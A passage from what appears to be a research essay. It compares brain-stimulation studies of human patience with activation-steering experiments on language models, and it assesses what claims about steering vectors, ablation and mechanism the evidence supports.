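A second test removes all activity along u and checks whether the model still takes the delay into account. If it doesn't, the removal was enough to disrupt the choice, but other directions may also be involved. Similarly, *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* points out that a brain lesion that impairs a function is sufficient to cause the impairment, but other lesions might cause it too.

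If removing the direction has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice, where an area on each side of the brain keeps a planned movement ready. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move. Each side could apparently restore the other, so silencing only one would have made the area look unimportant. Researchers should therefore remove the direction at several layers and at every token before concluding that a language model doesn't use it.

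### Where three experiments stand

The table puts Figner and colleagues' TMS experiment on the same scale as the two papers on steering time preference. For the TMS experiment, "direction" in the second and fifth claims means the stimulated brain site.

| Experiment | Strongest claim supported | Partial evidence for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figner and colleagues | 2, with moderate confidence | 3 and 5 | No measurement between stimulation and choice |
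| Mráz and Shenk | 1 | 2 and 3 | No vectors for rival meanings |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | 1, tentatively | 5, for layers but not for the vector | No control vectors |

Figner and colleagues' results support the second claim because left-sided stimulation had more effect than sham or right-sided stimulation, and later experiments found a similar effect on the left. Confidence in this claim is only moderate because the groups were small and Ballard and colleagues found an effect on both sides. The evidence for the third claim is partial because stimulation changed choices only when an immediate reward was available, which is narrower than a general change in patience.

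Unlike most steering experiments, the TMS experiment also provides some evidence for the fifth claim. Bergmann and Hartwigsen point out that stimulation can't create a complex mental function by itself and only alters activity that the task has already started. If disrupting that activity changes people's choices, the activity was probably helping to produce them. This isn't proof, because the effect could have come from a connected region.

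Mráz and Shenk's results clearly support the first claim, with large effects in both directions on two kinds of question. Their random vectors provide some evidence for the second claim, but they used only one per layer and matched it only by length, which isn't enough. The money questions partly support the third claim, although the model was only giving advice. The results can't yet establish the fourth claim, since Mráz and Shenk describe their choices of layer and strength as exploratory and don't claim that unrelated abilities survive the strongest settings.

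Rios-Sialer and colleagues offer more tentative support for the first claim. In their sweeps, the score for long-term answers rose with each increase in strength at every layer, which is unlikely to be chance. But the score came from only 20 questions, and they report no tests of steering with random or unrelated vectors. Their best setting also used a strength of 50, close to the 60 at which the text became incoherent in pilot runs.

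They come closer to the fifth claim than Mráz and Shenk do, since replacing the output of attention at layer 24 changed the model's choice. They also found that the important components lay about 60 to 70% of the way through models of different sizes. Hu and colleagues regard such stability as a sign that an explanation is at the right level of detail. But the experiments replaced a component's entire output, while the steering vector is a single direction from another layer and another set of texts. Nobody has shown that the information passing through layer 24 lies along that vector.

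### Does useful control require knowing the mechanism?

A company that wants its savings assistant to give more patient advice may not care how the vector works, as long as a fixed setting produces the intended multiplier on hundreds of independent prompts and does no damage. For one model, one setting and one kind of question, the fourth claim is enough, and also requiring the fifth claim, about mechanism, would only delay a useful tool.

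The usual reply is that conditions change when the developer updates the model, users hold longer conversations, or the assistant starts to reason before it answers. The 1% limit applies only to the range of prompts that the researchers sampled. If the vector works by making advice less urgent, it might do well on calm questions about money but fail when a user writes that they have ten minutes to decide. Someone could predict that failure from the mechanism but not from the success rate alone.

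The company could answer that it will test again, which is much cheaper for a model than for a group of patients. That works when it can foresee the new conditions and collect examples of them, but less well when the important cases are rare or the effects of a bad decision take years to appear, as they often do for decisions about the distant future. Knowing the mechanism also helps the company decide what to retest. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the direction encoding a time horizon shifts from one part of the prompt to another, and settles only where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A vector recorded at one position may therefore fail at another, which is a good reason to test long conversations first.

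Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's internal representation of time while the model runs, and intervening if the representation drifts. This application does need the fifth claim, because if the model doesn't use the direction being monitored, the readings could look normal while its choices change.

### How far brains are a guide

Another objection is that brains are a poor model for this work, because a researcher can reset, copy and exactly perturb a language model but not a person. He et al. argue that the two fields should share methods, but accept that differences between brains and artificial networks may limit the connection.

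The objection is correct about several problems that make stimulation experiments hard:

- Resetting the model removes after-effects, fatigue and practice, so the order of the conditions doesn't matter.
- Copying it removes differences between the treated and untreated groups, because the same model can serve as both.
- Exact perturbation removes doubt about whether the intervention reached its target and how strong it was there.
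- The model doesn't hear a coil click or feel an electrode itch, so the researcher needs no sham to imitate those sensations.
- The researcher can record every activation between the intervention and the answer, where neuroscientists have to rely on simulations and scans.

Other problems remain because they don't depend on biology. An answer is still only indirect evidence of a preference, later layers respond to the intervention, and a vector for patience may also encode urgency. The resulting state may also be unnatural, even when we know exactly which vector was added. According to Bergmann and Hartwigsen, a TMS pulse excites neurons that the task wasn't using and then suppresses activity for roughly 50 to 150 milliseconds. A large steering vector may likewise produce activity unlike anything the model produces on its own.

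Researchers can't test everything even with exact copies of a model. They can disable each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers in turn, but if two layers can do the same job, neither will seem to matter. There are 630 pairs of layers, and almost 69 billion possible combinations of any size. Neuroscientists have used artificial networks to study this problem. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* examines the traditional practice of disturbing one element at a time, using a network that researchers can change however they like.

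Copies also don't increase the sample, since a thousand copies of Qwen3-32B are still one model.

Selective reporting is a bigger problem in language models than in human experiments, because each run takes little compute and researchers can try many settings and report only the best. No laboratory could try 98 kinds of stimulation on the same volunteers, but Mráz and Shenk tested 98 settings in their first experiment (seven layers at 14 nonzero strengths). They published the full sweep.

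Brain research is useful for understanding how an inference can fail, but it is little help in choosing where to intervene in a model. For example, the left DLPFC contributes to human patience, but that is no reason to expect a counterpart at any particular layer of Qwen3.
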